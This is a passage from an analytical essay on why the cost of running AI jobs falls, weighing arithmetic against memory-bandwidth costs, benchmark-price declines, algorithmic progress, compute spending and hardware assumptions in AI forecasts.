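After ten years, arithmetic is 23 times cheaper and bandwidth 1.7 times cheaper, but the job is only 3.2 times cheaper. Multiplying the two gains would wrongly give a factor of 40. Even if arithmetic then became free, the job would be only 3.4 times cheaper than at the start.

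On a logarithmic chart, the cost of this job flattens much as it would if a technology were nearing its limit, even though both components improve at constant rates. A slower decline in the cost of AI is therefore weak evidence that any one technology has reached its limit.

Costs add up like this when a chip does the two kinds of work one after the other. Language models come close to this, since arithmetic limits prefill and bandwidth limits decode. If a program overlaps the two perfectly, the slower kind sets the running time, and a job that starts out balanced becomes only 1.7 times cheaper in ten years.

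The same thing can happen within a single chip generation. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's GB300 racks have 50% more FP4 arithmetic than its GB200 racks but the same memory bandwidth. The half-and-half job would run 1.2 times as fast on a GB300 rack as on a GB200 rack.

### Changing the split

Engineers would probably try to reduce the costs that make up 93% of the bill. The table shows what the job would cost in year ten if they made each of four changes alone.

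| Change | Arithmetic | Data movement | Total | Gain since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21,000 | $290,000 | $311,000 | 3.2× |
| Half as much arithmetic | $11,000 | $290,000 | $301,000 | 3.3× |
| Batches twice as large | $21,000 | $145,000 | $166,000 | 6.0× |
| Half as many bits per value | $11,000 | $145,000 | $156,000 | 6.4× |
| A new algorithm that moves a tenth of the data | $21,000 | $29,000 | $50,000 | 20× |

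The last row resembles what FlashAttention did for attention. Arithmetic would again make up 43% of the cost, so the yearly gain would rise from 8% to 18%. A chart of the job's cost would show a sudden drop followed by several years of fast progress. This would look like the start of a new S-curve, even though the hardware trends had not changed.

Batching has a ceiling of its own. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives the number of operations per value moved, for an m × d matrix of weights and L tokens, as

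2mdL / (md + dL + mL)

For the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in the roofline example, this can never exceed 8,192, however large the batch. Key-value caches limit the gain further in long conversations, and only so many bits can be cut from number formats. New algorithms have no limit that is as easy to calculate, so forecasts depend heavily on how fast algorithms have improved so far.

### The falling price of a test score

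Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how much it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark. They took the tokens each model used on the test and multiplied them by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

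The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points, its 90% interval is wide enough to include no progress.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that costs fell faster, 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

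The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly over time. It falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across score levels. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which is not much faster than hardware improvements alone would lower them.

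An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to including more models, starting later, and counting all the tokens a model uses. Reasoning models often have a low price per token but use a great many tokens.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, gives the slowest estimate. The posted price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu's index tracks posted prices across the market, while the faster estimates track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Buyers have to keep switching to the cheapest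 option to get the faster decline, since the price of any one model falls little.

Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. The faster estimates also rely on benchmark scores, so leaked questions could distort them.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

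To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues treated the decline as a product of three factors:

fall in price = competition × hardware × algorithms

They used open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download and run these models, so many providers can offer the same one, and its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware costs and attributed the rest to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

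| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

The two estimates for algorithms agree well, but each has a wide 90% interval, from about 1.5 to 7. They also depend on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, not just the best bargains, the GPQA price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware.

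The hardware factor is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1.43, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which gives 1.30. Correcting this raises the factor for algorithms to about 3.5. More seriously, the estimate covers only arithmetic performance. If memory bandwidth sets most of the cost of generating text, and bandwidth per dollar improves by 5.6% a year, hardware contributed even less and the remainder for GPQA is 4.4. That remainder also includes the effects of better kernels, larger batches and shorter number formats, so it measures everything except the chip's price and peak speed.

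Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured after controlling for hardware. But that gain was spread over 2023 to 2025. If that period was two full years, efficiency rose about 1.8-fold a year, much slower than threefold a year.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objects that investors have let AI companies subsidise their users, and expects the curve to be flatter if the losses were added back. Competition among providers of open models reduces this problem but may not remove it, since investors can cover those providers' losses too.

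### Gains that depend on scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their estimate assumes that better algorithms reduce this computation by the same factor for small and large models.

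*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, disputes this. Estimates like Ho's imply that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient over those years. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models to measure what each had contributed, and these explained a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grew with the amount of computation.

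The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose the error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old algorithm and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is the computation used in training and b is larger than a. To match the new algorithm at C, the old one needs computation proportional to C^(b/a), so

efficiency gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 1.2 times a, training with 1,000 times as much computation makes the new algorithm's advantage four times as large. A developer who trains only small models does not get this extra gain.

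If algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, they can keep lowering costs after chips stop improving. If they do depend on it, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger budgets and cheaper chips, and a hardware plateau would slow that progress too. The evidence for scale dependence comes mostly from one change of architecture and is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments. Many of the other innovations showed little scale dependence, so the evidence may apply more to the period from 2012 to 2023 than to the next decade. Cheap models could still depend on scale indirectly, because developers train many of them on the output of expensive ones.

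### More spending or cheaper computing

The cost of reaching a given test score falls every year, but customers and developers keep moving to harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. With cost held constant, GPQA scores improved about half as fast as they did otherwise, so higher spending explains part of what looks like technical progress.

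The same is true of the world's computing capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that growth may have slowed further, but that the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

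According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter rose 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose by a factor of 16, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion a quarter, and performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. In 2023 all of the growth came from spending, since performance per dollar fell slightly. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, spending and performance per dollar contributed about equally.

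Individual companies have increased their budgets even faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $1 trillion a year in a little over two years. Epoch AI reports that all companies' combined capital spending on AI is only now approaching that level, so budgets may reach a limit well before chips do.

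Measuring only arithmetic understates recent progress in running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all chips sold so far, not just new ones. The index behind them, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

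This can be reconciled with the half-and-half example, in which memory holds costs back. The 5.6% trend for bandwidth covers 18 years, while bandwidth per dollar tripled from the H100 to Rubin. Newer systems also connect more chips, so they can split a model's weights among them and read all the parts at once. Li's figures measure capacity rather than cost per unit of work, so they include the effect of buying more chips. Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices high even as hardware improves.

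### Hardware in AI forecasts

Cotra's 2020 projection of computing prices was part of a widely cited forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It assumed that prices would halve about every 2.5 years and could fall at most a millionfold. A millionfold fall takes 20 halvings, or about 50 years, so the projected curve is effectively exponential until well past the middle of the century.

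Cotra's hardware assumption has held up fairly well. Halving the cost of computing every 2.5 years implies a fourfold gain in computing per dollar from 2020 to 2025. On Epoch AI's bit-adjusted scale, the GB300 of 2025 offers 3.7 times as much computing per dollar as the A100 of 2020. Rated by its 8-bit speed, it offers only 2.4 times as much. Cotra's assumption about algorithms has held up less well. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but later estimates for language models put the halving time at about eight months.

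A more recent forecast, Romeo Dean's compute supplement to the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), focuses less on prices. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. Capacity grew somewhat faster than that, 2.6-fold, in the year to mid-2026. The forecast covers less than three years, about one or two chip generations, so it can avoid the choice between an exponential and an S-curve that forecasts looking decades ahead have to make.

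### One job, three forecasts

The following forecasts start from the same $1 million job and the same past growth of 37% a year in arithmetic per dollar:

- In the unbroken exponential, growth continues at 37% a year.
- In the chain with a late successor, the technologies have the same tenfold steps and six-year climbs as in the earlier worked example, but they normally arrive every 7.3 years, which gives average growth of 37%. Today is the midpoint of the current technology, and the next one arrives five years late, delaying all later ones equally.
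- In the single S-curve, arithmetic per dollar levels off at ten times today's value. This is about the further gain in efficiency that Dally expected in 2024.

The table gives the costs of an all-arithmetic job and the half-and-half job, with bandwidth per dollar still improving by 5.6% a year.

| Job | Year | Unbroken exponential | Late successor | Single S-curve | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
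| All arithmetic | 5 | $207,000 | $539,000 | $286,000 | 2.6 |
| All arithmetic | 10 | $43,000 | $222,000 | $139,000 | 5.2 |
| All arithmetic | 20 | $1,800 | $8,200 | $102,000 | 55 |
| Half and half | 5 | $484,000 | $650,000 | $524,000 | 1.3 |
| Half and half | 10 | $311,000 | $401,000 | $359,000 | 1.3 |
| Half and half | 20 | $169,000 | $172,000 | $219,000 | 1.3 |

For the first ten years, the late successor is worse than a permanent ceiling. An observer in year five would see arithmetic per dollar up by a factor of only 1.9 and could easily conclude that progress was over, yet by year 20 the job costs a twelfth as much as under the single S-curve. (The order depends on the starting points, since the chain begins halfway up its current wave and the single S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling.)

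An error in the growth rate can matter as much as an error in the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for recent growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. Over 20 years, those rates would give gains of about 470-fold and 25,000-fold, also a factor of 54 apart. The usual formulas for forecast errors would widen the range further.

In the half-and-half job, the shape of the curve for arithmetic hardly affects the total cost, because moving data soon accounts for nearly all of it. The shape matters more if better algorithms or memory reduce the cost of moving data. For example, if an algorithm left only a tenth as much data to move from the start, the 20-year forecasts would differ by a factor of 3.8.

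Better algorithms could lower the cost of reaching a fixed test score by more than all of this. A threefold gain each year would compound to 59,000-fold in ten years, compared with 23-fold for arithmetic. But Roodman and Bye found that price declines slow as a given score gets older, which makes such a long extrapolation doubtful. Hardware costs matter more to a developer training the most capable model it can afford, because it spends the savings from better algorithms on a larger training run.
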